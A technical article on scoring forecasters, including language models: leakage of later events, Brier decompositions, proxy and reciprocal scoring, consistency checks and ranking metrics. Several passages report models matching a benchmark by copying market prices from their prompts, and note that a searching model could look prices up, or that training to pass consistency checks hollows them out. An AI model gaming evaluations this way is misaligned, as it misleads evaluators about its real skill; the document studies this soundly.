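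Search engines can also reveal later events, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, among pages from before October 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The ranking of correctly dated pages can leak information too. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 favoured US politics, and a search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. Filters can remove articles that state the outcome, but they can't correct a ranking shaped by later events.

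FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo reduce this problem by searching their own archives instead of the live web. FutureSim also blocks access to files from later dates. Both rank articles with a language model from 2025, which can't have learned from events in 2026. Dating articles is still a weak point, since Forecast-Dojo relies mainly on the date stated on the page, which may be wrong.

Finally, the choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If an evaluator uses that question in 2025 because it has already settled, the answer must be "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues looked for similar clues in existing datasets:

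- At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had settled early, so a forecaster who knew they had settled could work out the answer.
- In *PROPHET*, the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, the same kind of reasoning made at least 10% of the questions trivial.
- On yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues generated from news articles, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

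Paleka and colleagues estimate, admittedly subjectively, that over 90% of the questions in that last dataset were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

### Who is responsible for the assumptions?

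Even a rerun without leaks can be too lenient on A, because the bad assumption that there would be no war was part of A's forecast. As with a conditional question, B also gets no credit for having allowed for the risk of war.

How far this objection applies depends on who chose the assumption. CBO must leave future laws out of its projections, so blaming it for missing them would be unfair. ECB staff don't adjust futures prices by their own judgement, but using futures is a choice. The OECD and the Reserve Bank of Australia instead assume that oil prices will stay constant, and Chahad and colleagues found that this assumption would have slightly reduced the ECB's errors. No rule requires an AI system to ignore wars when it is asked for the plain probability of a summit, so it is responsible for allowing for them.

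The evaluator can therefore score the assumptions separately by comparing them with what others expected at the time. CBO (2023) compares its economic forecasts with the administration's and with an average of about 50 private forecasts. Agreement with other forecasters only partly justifies an assumption, because they may share the same mistake. All the main forecasters underestimated euro-area inflation in 2021, and many relied on the same futures prices.

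With an AI forecaster, the evaluator can work out the assumption even if nobody asked about it at the time. This takes two reruns, one with the war and one with a statement that there will be no war. The probability of war implied by the original forecast is then

(forecast without war − original forecast) / (forecast without war − forecast with war).

For B, the implied probability of war is (0.95 − 0.865) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 10%, and for A it is zero. The evaluator can score these probabilities like answers to a separate question about the war. The method assumes that a model's answers are consistent with one another, and Potash found that some models are less consistent than others. An error of one percentage point in the original forecast shifts the implied probability by about 1.2 points, so the evaluator should average several runs before concluding that a model ignored a small risk.

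## What does breaking up the Brier score show about luck?

An evaluator who has only a list of old forecasts and outcomes can't rerun the forecaster, but can split the average Brier score into parts. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) provides the standard method. One of the three parts is called "uncertainty", but after a shock it is a very poor measure of how much of the score came from chance.

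### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Put all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. In a group with forecast f, let o be the share of the events that happened. A share o of the questions score (1 − f)² and the rest score f². By the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, the group's average score is

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o).

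The next step is to average over the groups, giving larger groups more weight. Let ō be the base rate, meaning the share of all the events that happened. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out, the average of o(1 − o) equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)². Therefore

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Murphy calls the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Despite the name, a high value is bad, and 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution is higher when the groups' observed frequencies are further from the base rate, and higher resolution improves the score. Someone who gives every question the same forecast has a resolution of 0. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, and equals the score of a forecaster who knew the base rate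 in advance and stated it every time.

### A shock that looks like bad calibration

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a probability of 0.8 and another 50 a probability of 0.2. In a normal period, 40 events in the first group and 10 in the second happen. In another period, a shock that affects both groups halves these counts to 20 and 5.

| Period | Events at 0.8 | Events at 0.2 | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
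|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Shock | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.085 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The forecasts are identical in the two rows, and the events forecast at 0.8 still happened four times as often as those forecast at 0.2. Taken literally, though, the second row would mean that the forecaster had become badly calibrated and lost three-quarters of their resolution, on questions with less uncertainty than before.

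If the shock was too unlikely to affect a sensible forecast, 0.8 and 0.2 were the right probabilities in both periods. The forecaster could expect a score of 0.16 and received 0.25, so luck made the score worse by 0.09. That 0.09 is the net change across all three terms. Reliability adds 0.085 and the lost resolution adds 0.0675, but the fall in uncertainty, the term that sounds most like luck, takes away 0.0625.

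### Why uncertainty isn't luck

The unavoidable chance in a single question is p(1 − p), where p is its true probability. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes around the base rate, which also includes the differences between questions. In a long record of independent questions,

uncertainty = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across questions.

In the normal period, the uncertainty of 0.25 is the sum of 0.16 and 0.09. A forecaster can't reduce the 0.16, but can remove the 0.09 by telling the likely events from the unlikely ones. If 50 events were certain to happen and 50 were impossible, uncertainty would still be 0.25, but none of it would come from luck.

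MacKay calls the uncertainty term "intrinsic and unavoidable", which is true in the sense that no forecast can change it. But a forecaster can easily get a Brier score lower than this term. The term also doesn't measure how surprising the outcomes were. It fell in the example because the shock moved the base rate from 50% to 25%. A shock that moved the base rate from 10% to 40% would have raised the term from 0.09 to 0.24.

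Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate the unavoidable part of the score from the rest. In their example, half the events have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster says 50% every time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, all of which is uncertainty in Murphy's split. In the new split, 0.16 of the score comes from failing to use available information and only 0.09 is unavoidable. To use this split, the evaluator must know the best possible forecast for each question. They suggest using a simulation, where the probabilities are known, or a strong reference model as a stand-in, though for wars and elections the stand-in may be wrong too.

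### A hundred questions about one conclave

A more useful forecast can also look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues show this with a papal election in which forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chance of becoming pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
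|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Front-runners at 10% | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the cardinals. The second gains more from resolution than they lose on reliability, so the full Brier score correctly ranks them ahead of the first. An evaluator who compared only calibration would wrongly choose the first forecaster.

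The second forecaster's bad calibration may not be a fault. Exactly one cardinal wins, so the share of the five front-runners elected can only be 20% or 0%. A forecast of 10% for each will look wrong by ten percentage points whatever happens, even if it is exactly right. The hundred questions amount to one observation because they all depend on the same election, just as questions about a hundred summits would if a single war would disrupt them all.

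### Bins and small samples

Murphy's formula is exact when every group contains a single forecast value. A language model may give hundreds of different values, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and the result depends on which bins they choose. If all the forecasts in the normal period went into one bin, the three terms would add up to 0.25 instead of the actual 0.16. If every question had its own bin, each observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and the whole Brier score would count as poor reliability.

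Less extreme choices of bins matter too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted forecast probabilities against observed frequencies for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 bins of equal width produced drastically different plots.

Small groups also make good forecasters look miscalibrated, because ten events forecast at 0.75 can't happen exactly 75% of the time. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected reliability term is the sum of p(1 − p) over the groups, divided by the number of questions. That is 0.003 for the forecaster with two groups of 50, and 0.017 for one with ten groups of ten at forecasts from 0.05 to 0.95. The same chance variation between groups inflates resolution. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the usual calculation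 therefore gives too optimistic an estimate of the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration.

One correction subtracts the estimated chance variation, o(1 − o)/(n − 1), from the squared gap of each group of n questions. In the normal period this gives a reliability of −0.003, although the true value can't be negative. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives approximate margins of error for the three terms and finds that bias-corrected estimates vary more than uncorrected ones.

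None of this helps much with a shock. In the shock period the correction lowers reliability only from 0.085 to 0.082, because it assumes that chance acts on each question independently.

### Choosing the bins automatically

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that doesn't require choosing bins. It assumes that events with higher forecasts should happen at least as often as events with lower ones. The algorithm sorts the questions by forecast and starts with each distinct forecast value in its own group. Whenever a group has a lower event frequency than the group with the next lower forecasts, the algorithm merges the two, repeating until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. The recalibrated forecast for each question is its group's event frequency.

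The evaluator now compares the Brier scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination, which corresponds to resolution, is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score. Neither can be negative, and the original score always equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base rate's score.

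In Niamey, the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 simulations had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the base rate's 0.244. Its miscalibration under CORP was 0.066. Its discrimination was 0.044, so it did contain useful information about rain. Perfect recalibration in hindsight would have improved its score to 0.200, but a version that forecasters actually corrected with statistical methods reached only 0.232. Hindsight can therefore overstate how much recalibration would help in practice.

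CORP gives exactly Murphy's terms if the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts. They do in both periods of the 100-question example, so CORP also counts the shock as 0.085 of miscalibration. CORP's margins of error assume that the questions are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold in practice.

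Changing the score doesn't remove the problem either. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts. The score's own measure of distance replaces the squared gaps. It is how much worse a forecaster does by saying f when the right probability is o. For the log score, this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate. In the example, the log score worsens from 0.50 to 0.71. Reliability rises from 0 to 0.21, while uncertainty falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

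### Bias, information and noise

The BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each of three faults contributes to a forecaster's errors. The paper introduces the model with an example in which a forecaster predicts the chance that a researcher's two coin flips will both land heads. With no other information, the right answer is 0.25.

- A forecaster who learns the first flip says 0 or 0.5. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation is information.
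- A forecaster who learns the result of an unrelated flip, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 0 or 0.5. This variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is noise.
- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36, which is bias.

For real events, the model imagines a total Z\* of all the evidence for and against the event, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster forms an impression Z of this total. On a scale where Z\* has a variance of 1,

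bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
information = covariance of Z and Z\*
noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*.

The forecaster reports Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a value on a bell curve into a probability. Nobody observes Z\*, so the researchers estimate the three quantities from many forecasts and outcomes. They then calculate how much the expected Brier score would change if one group had the other's bias, information or noise. As with the war and the parts shortage, the size of each effect depends on the order of the changes, so they average over all six orders.

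In data from the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.08 a month before the questions settled, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals. Satopää and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement to less noise, a third to less bias, and the rest to more information.

"Noise" here means variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens, such as reacting to irrelevant news or turning the same hunch into 60% one day and 75% the next. Evaluators can reduce it without making the world more predictable. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same researchers found that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Luck in an outcome falls under the information part of the model, because evidence that nobody could have had yet keeps a forecaster's information below its maximum of 1.

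The model assumes that Z and Z\* follow bell curves, that the forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that they are unaware of their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them. Most importantly for luck, it assumes that outcomes and forecasts are independent from one event to the next. Satopää and colleagues checked this on their tournament data, where the average correlation between forecasts on different events was 0.12, and their simulations still gave reasonable estimates with some dependence between outcomes. But those questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, so a single shock was unlikely to affect most of them. If a shock halves the share of events that happen from 50% to 25% while the forecasts still average 50%, the model will tend to estimate an upward bias.

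### What the decompositions found in language models

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues applied the BIN model to their five versions of the language model GPT-OSS-120B, each trained on a different proper score. The five scores were the Brier score, the log score, the "spherical" score and two "beta" scores, which put more weight on errors at low probabilities or near 50%. Each version answered the 965 test questions five times, giving 4,825 forecasts per version. The middle columns show how much each change improved on the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score.

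| Trained on | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Observed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.1653 |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.1648 |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% | 0.1680 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.1677 |
| Beta, near 50% | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% | 0.1731 |

The log and Brier versions had nearly the same score, but the Brier version extracted more information and the log version gave steadier answers. The difference matters to a user who can ask the same question several times, because taking the median answer removes some of the noise. With the median of five answers, the Brier version's lead grew from 0.0005 to 0.0017, which is still tiny.

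Turtel and colleagues retrained these two versions from three different random starting points. The log version then had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, so the ranking by score was probably due to luck in training. The difference in profile remained, and the probability that the Brier version used more information was above 99.9%. That figure assumes independent events, but a peace deal could have affected the outcomes of two of the questions. Both were asked in early December 2025, one about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine and the other about a payment system between India and Russia that would avoid Western channels.

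In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong used Murphy's method on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. They tested four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models, all released in 2024 or 2025, and gave them only the text of each question. On questions that settled after June 2025, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210 and the smaller 0.234.

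Li and colleagues compare Claude Opus's three terms on these later questions with its terms on questions that settled by the end of 2024, whose outcomes could have been in its training data.

| Questions settled | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| After June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The later score is better by 0.014, but uncertainty fell by 0.018, which more than accounts for the improvement. The scores therefore don't show that Opus predicts the future better than it recalls the past. Opus became better calibrated but worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and these two changes roughly cancelled. Its lead over the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. The decomposition is useful here because it shows that a change in the mix of outcomes can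 look like a change in skill.

The later questions are an imperfect test because three of the four Claude models may have learned some of the answers in training. Li and colleagues list training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for those three. The models also tended to make large errors on the same later questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between the squared errors of pairs of Claude models. If all four look badly calibrated in the same period, that is therefore not much stronger evidence of a shock, or of a fault, than if one does.

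### Splitting the record at the shock

An evaluator can learn more from the decomposition by applying it separately to the questions the shock could have affected and to the rest. Suppose half the questions in each group in the shock period were exposed, and the results were as follows.

| Questions | Events at 0.8 | Events at 0.2 | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
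| Not exposed | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Exposed | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| All | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.085 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The forecaster did exactly as well as usual on the questions that the shock couldn't affect, so a general loss of calibration is an unlikely explanation. If the unexposed events had also happened only half as often as forecast, the shock wouldn't explain the result well. Somebody who hasn't seen the outcomes should decide which questions were exposed, as with the condition in a conditional question. The split also shouldn't be too fine, because a few events can change the score on a small group of questions. On the same 34 geopolitical questions in Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, a gap that a handful of events could account for.

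Splitting by period shows when the errors arose, but the evaluator still has to judge the forecaster on the whole record. Suppose the record covers ten years with 100 questions each, and the shock occurs in one of those years. The right forecasts, allowing for a 10% risk of a shock each year, are 0.76 and 0.19. The table compares the reliability of two forecasters, one who gives those forecasts and one who ignores that risk and forecasts 0.8 and 0.2.

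| Period | Ignores the shock | Allows for the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Each normal year | 0 | 0.00085 |
| Shock year | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| All ten years together | 0.00085 | 0 |

Like A in the summit example, the forecaster who ignores the shock looks better in nine years out of ten. In the shock year both look terrible, but even an ideal forecaster would have shown most of the same apparent miscalibration. Only the combined record shows that the second forecaster had the probabilities right.

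The combined record still contains only one shock, so its margin of error is wide. Over the ten years, 380 of the 500 events forecast at 0.8 happened, or 76%. Treating the 500 questions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 72.3% to 79.7%, which is too narrow because the whole shortfall comes from a single bad year. At the same confidence level, one shock in ten years is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from 0.3% to 44.5%. If a shock always halves the number of events that happen, the right forecast for these questions could be anything from 0.62 to just under 0.80.

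## Can a forecast be judged without using the outcome?

Judging a forecaster takes a long time partly because each outcome is only rough evidence of the event's probability. An event with a 50% chance is recorded as either 0 or 1. An evaluator can instead score forecasts against a proxy, which is a better estimate of the probability, such as a later market price or an expert consensus.

### What a proxy gains and what it can cost

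A proxy z replaces the outcome y in the Brier score, so a forecast of q scores (q − z)². If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, their scores differ by (a − b)(a + b − 2z). If z has standard deviation s and its mean is the event's true probability p, this difference has the same expected value as with real outcomes, but its variance is 4(a − b)²s² instead of 4(a − b)²p(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the proxy's variance is 25 times smaller than the outcome's. Telling a perfect forecaster from a rival who says 0.6 then takes about 32 questions instead of 784, provided the proxy's errors are independent across questions. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves more generally that an unbiased proxy preserves the order of the forecasters, and makes the comparison more precise if it varies less than the outcome. An unbiased proxy between 0 and 1 can't vary more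 than the outcome, because a quantity in that range with mean p has the greatest variance when it is always 0 or 1.

Getting an unbiased proxy is harder. If the proxy is too high by 0.05 on average, the perfect forecaster at 0.5 and the rival at 0.6 are equally far from 0.55. They tie no matter how many questions the evaluator asks, and if the bias is larger, the rival wins.

The perfect forecaster's expected lead over a rival who is off by d is d² − 2dβ, where β is the proxy's bias. If the rival is too high as often as too low, the second term averages out and a constant bias doesn't change the average lead. But forecasters who make the same mistakes as the proxy score too well, and shared mistakes are likely when a crowd and a language model have read the same news.

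### Before the shock or after it

The date of the proxy determines whether a shock affects the score. Suppose a market always prices the summit correctly, given what people know at the time. A's forecast is still 0.95 and B's is 0.865.

| Price used as proxy | Price | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, while war is only a risk | 0.865 | 0.0072 | 0 |
| Later, no war (90% of cases) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0072 |
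| Later, war (10% of cases) | 0.10 | 0.7225 | 0.5852 |

The early price reflects the risk of war but not the war itself. B therefore gets credit for allowing for that risk, credit it would not get under annulment or an "if no war" clause. The later price includes the shock, and A again leads nine times in ten. Confirming B's advantage would take about 282 summits using the later price, compared with 507 using outcomes.

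Real traders may overlook the war, as A does. The early price would then be 0.95, and B would lose points for being right. Later prices tend to be better informed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, across 3,175 settled questions on ForecastBench, the price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. Scoring against a later price can also reward a forecaster who is ahead of the market. If the forecaster says 0.7 when the market price is 0.5, and the price then rises to 0.65, the forecast scores 0.0025 and the old price scores 0.0225.

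The evaluator has to choose the date without knowing whether a shock will come. If the evaluator used the outcome when there was no war and the last pre-war price when there was one, the average value that forecasters were scored against would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.865, or 0.9415. That is much closer to A's forecast than to B's, so A would win, as under annulment.

### When honesty still pays

If a proxy has mean m and standard deviation s, a forecaster who reports q expects a score of (q − m)² + s², which is lowest when q = m. Honest reporting is therefore optimal only if m equals the true probability. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that the squared-error proxy score is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased at every true probability. Individual proxy values can be wrong, but forecasters who believe that the proxy is 0.05 too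 high on average will do best by adding 0.05 to their own forecasts.

For their own proxy, Witkowski and colleagues took the average forecast ȳ on each question and pushed it away from 50%:

z = ȳ² / (ȳ² + (1 − ȳ)²).

This adjustment raises an average forecast of 0.7 to 0.84 because each person usually knows only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time, and two people each privately see a different flip. If both see heads, each will give the next flip a 68% chance of heads, but someone who had seen both flips would give it 76%.

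They tested this proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, using pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. They estimate that with 30 questions, ordinary Brier scores picked the better forecaster 82% of the time and proxy scores 73%. The proxy did slightly better with up to four questions, when luck in the outcomes matters most. With more questions, its accuracy rose more slowly than that of Brier scores, probably because it was somewhat biased.

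An evaluator who knows how often a yes-or-no proxy is wrong can remove the bias. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes "surrogate" scoring rules that do this. Let e₀ be the chance that the proxy is 1 when the true answer is 0, and e₁ the chance that it is 0 when the true answer is 1. For comparing Brier scores, the correction amounts to replacing the proxy value z with (z − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁). With error rates of 10% and 20%, a 1 becomes 1.29 and a 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected values are right on average, but they are further apart than 0 and 1, so the correction adds noise.

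Evidence on how people respond to proxy scores is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports an experiment on low-probability events in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score. In another study, people predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median answer. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers compared their answers with the true figures.

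### Forecasting the other group's forecast

Some questions never get an outcome, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a mask mandate that the government never imposed. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into two groups and paying each person for getting close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should then give their own best estimate of the truth.

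Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can agree without being right. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could win by all answering zero, without doing any research. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the research, the others can expect to match that person only by doing it too.

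Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other group lacks. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody does.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 vaccinations, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes (outcome scoring), another for forecasts close to superforecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring), and a control group through a random draw. The researchers measured errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better. For central estimates, the median participant scored −0.53 with outcome scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a measure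 covering each person's full range of estimates, outcome scoring did somewhat better, at −0.61 against −0.51.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. In early August 2020, the median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths for that year, and the reported figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September. Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both teams share. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range risks, where a shared error matters even more because it could go unnoticed for decades.

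### Scoring AI against the crowd

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used proxy scoring for AI systems. Many of its questions came from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Until such a question settled, a model's score on it was the squared distance between the model's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. The organisers updated these scores every night and switched to the outcome once it was known. This let them start ranking models without waiting years for distant questions to settle.

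Some models also received the crowd forecast in their prompts. On questions from the platforms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 with that forecast and 0.133 without it. On the benchmark's other questions, which came from datasets, it scored 0.138 either way.

Paleka and colleagues object that a model can match such a standard by looking up the price. If the crowd says 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5, a model that copies the crowd gets the best possible score of 0, while a model that gives the true probability gets a worse score of 0.01. The nightly updates reduced this problem, because a copied forecast scores worse when the price moves towards the truth. Copying therefore works best on questions that resolve far in the future and whose prices hardly change, where an evaluator most needs a proxy for the outcome.

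Models have copied market prices they were shown. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench now has a separate leaderboard for models that receive no market forecasts and have no outside tools. The restriction on tools matters because a model that can search could look up a price left out of its prompt.

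Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price openly and measuring how much they improve on it. The evaluator can't use the same price to measure that improvement, because any departure from it would count as an error. The evaluator needs either a later price or the outcome to tell whether the model's forecast was better than the original price.

### Checking forecasts against each other

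An evaluator can also test a forecaster without any outside standard. If a model gives a summit a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one forecast is wrong. Whatever the true probability is, the squared errors of the two forecasts must average at least 0.0025. This minimum doesn't depend on whether the summit happens, so luck doesn't affect it.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* turns ten rules of probability into automated tests. A language model writes sets of related questions, and the forecaster answers each question separately. The main measure of inconsistency treats the answers as prices and calculates how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a forecast f that an event will happen and g that it won't, the profit is

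−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%, give 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they are also off by ten points, but they give 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. A second measure is how far the answers are from those of a forecaster who runs many simulations of the world and counts how often each event happens.

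The researchers tested eight language models from 2024 with various prompts and compared their inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions that had since settled. The table shows the correlations for the profit measure. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from platforms | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
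| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P × "Q given P" = "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
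| P is the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two rules that multiply conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but several other rules were nearly useless on the news questions. More capable models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy reflects general ability. The models' error rates on the multiple-choice exam MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the profit measure's 0.62 and 0.49. The simulation-based measure did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.

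Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In one experiment, researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions under particular rules. The answers became more consistent under those rules, but they didn't reliably become more consistent under the other rules or more accurate. So if developers train models to pass consistency checks, passing will become weaker evidence of accuracy.

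A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes several of the checks. Forecaster A can pass all ten by giving war no chance and the summit a 95% chance, and keeping every related forecast consistent with those two. Forecaster B can also pass all ten, so the checks can't show which of them is right about the risk of war.

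## How should a predicted ranking be scored?

Forecasts often rank several options rather than predict a single event. An AI system that proposes hundreds of research ideas needs a way to choose which to test first, and an investor wants to know which companies will do best. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models and people ranked 30 projects by how much money each would raise. They finished by November 2, 2025, while fundraising was still under way, and the researchers posted the predictions online before anyone knew the results.

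A forecaster can predict a single order, such as ABC (A first, B second, C third), or give a probability to every possible order. A forecaster can also give probabilities for ordered categories, such as whether a project will miss, reach or double its target. These tasks need different scores, and a score meant for one can penalize an honest answer to another.

### Naming one order

Almost every predicted ranking of 30 projects would be wrong if it had to match the outcome exactly. Kendall's distance gives partial credit by counting the pairs of items that the forecast and the outcome put in opposite orders. The distance between ABC and BCA is 2, because the rankings disagree on the order of A and B and of A and C, but both put B ahead of C.

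Many studies instead report Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, shows that tau equals twice the share of pairs in the right order, minus 1. A forecaster who gets 80% of the pairs right therefore has a tau of 0.6.

Suppose ABC has a probability of 0.4, and BCA and CBA have 0.3 each.

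| Named order | Chance of being exactly right | Expected Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40% | 1.5 |
| BCA | 30% | 1.1 |
| CBA | 30% | 1.5 |
| BAC | 0% | 1.3 |

ABC is the most likely order, but when it is wrong, it has at least two of the three pairs wrong. B and C each have a 60% chance of beating A, and B has a 70% chance of beating C. BCA picks the more likely winner in all three pairs, so its expected distance, the average number of pairs it gets wrong, is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1. The expected distance is 1.5 for ABC and only 1.3 for BAC, even though BAC can't happen.

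The more likely results for each pair can also contradict one another. If the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each have a one-in-three chance, then A probably beats B, B probably beats C, and C probably beats A. No order agrees with all three results, and ABC, BCA and CAB tie for the lowest expected distance.

A ranking provides less evidence than it would if its pairs were independent. Thirty projects form 435 pairs, but there are only 30 results, and one project's unexpected collapse affects all 29 pairs that include it. If someone ranks the projects at random, the share of pairs in the right order has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, the same as the share of heads in about 60 independent coin flips. That person has roughly a 6% chance of getting at least 60% of the pairs right.

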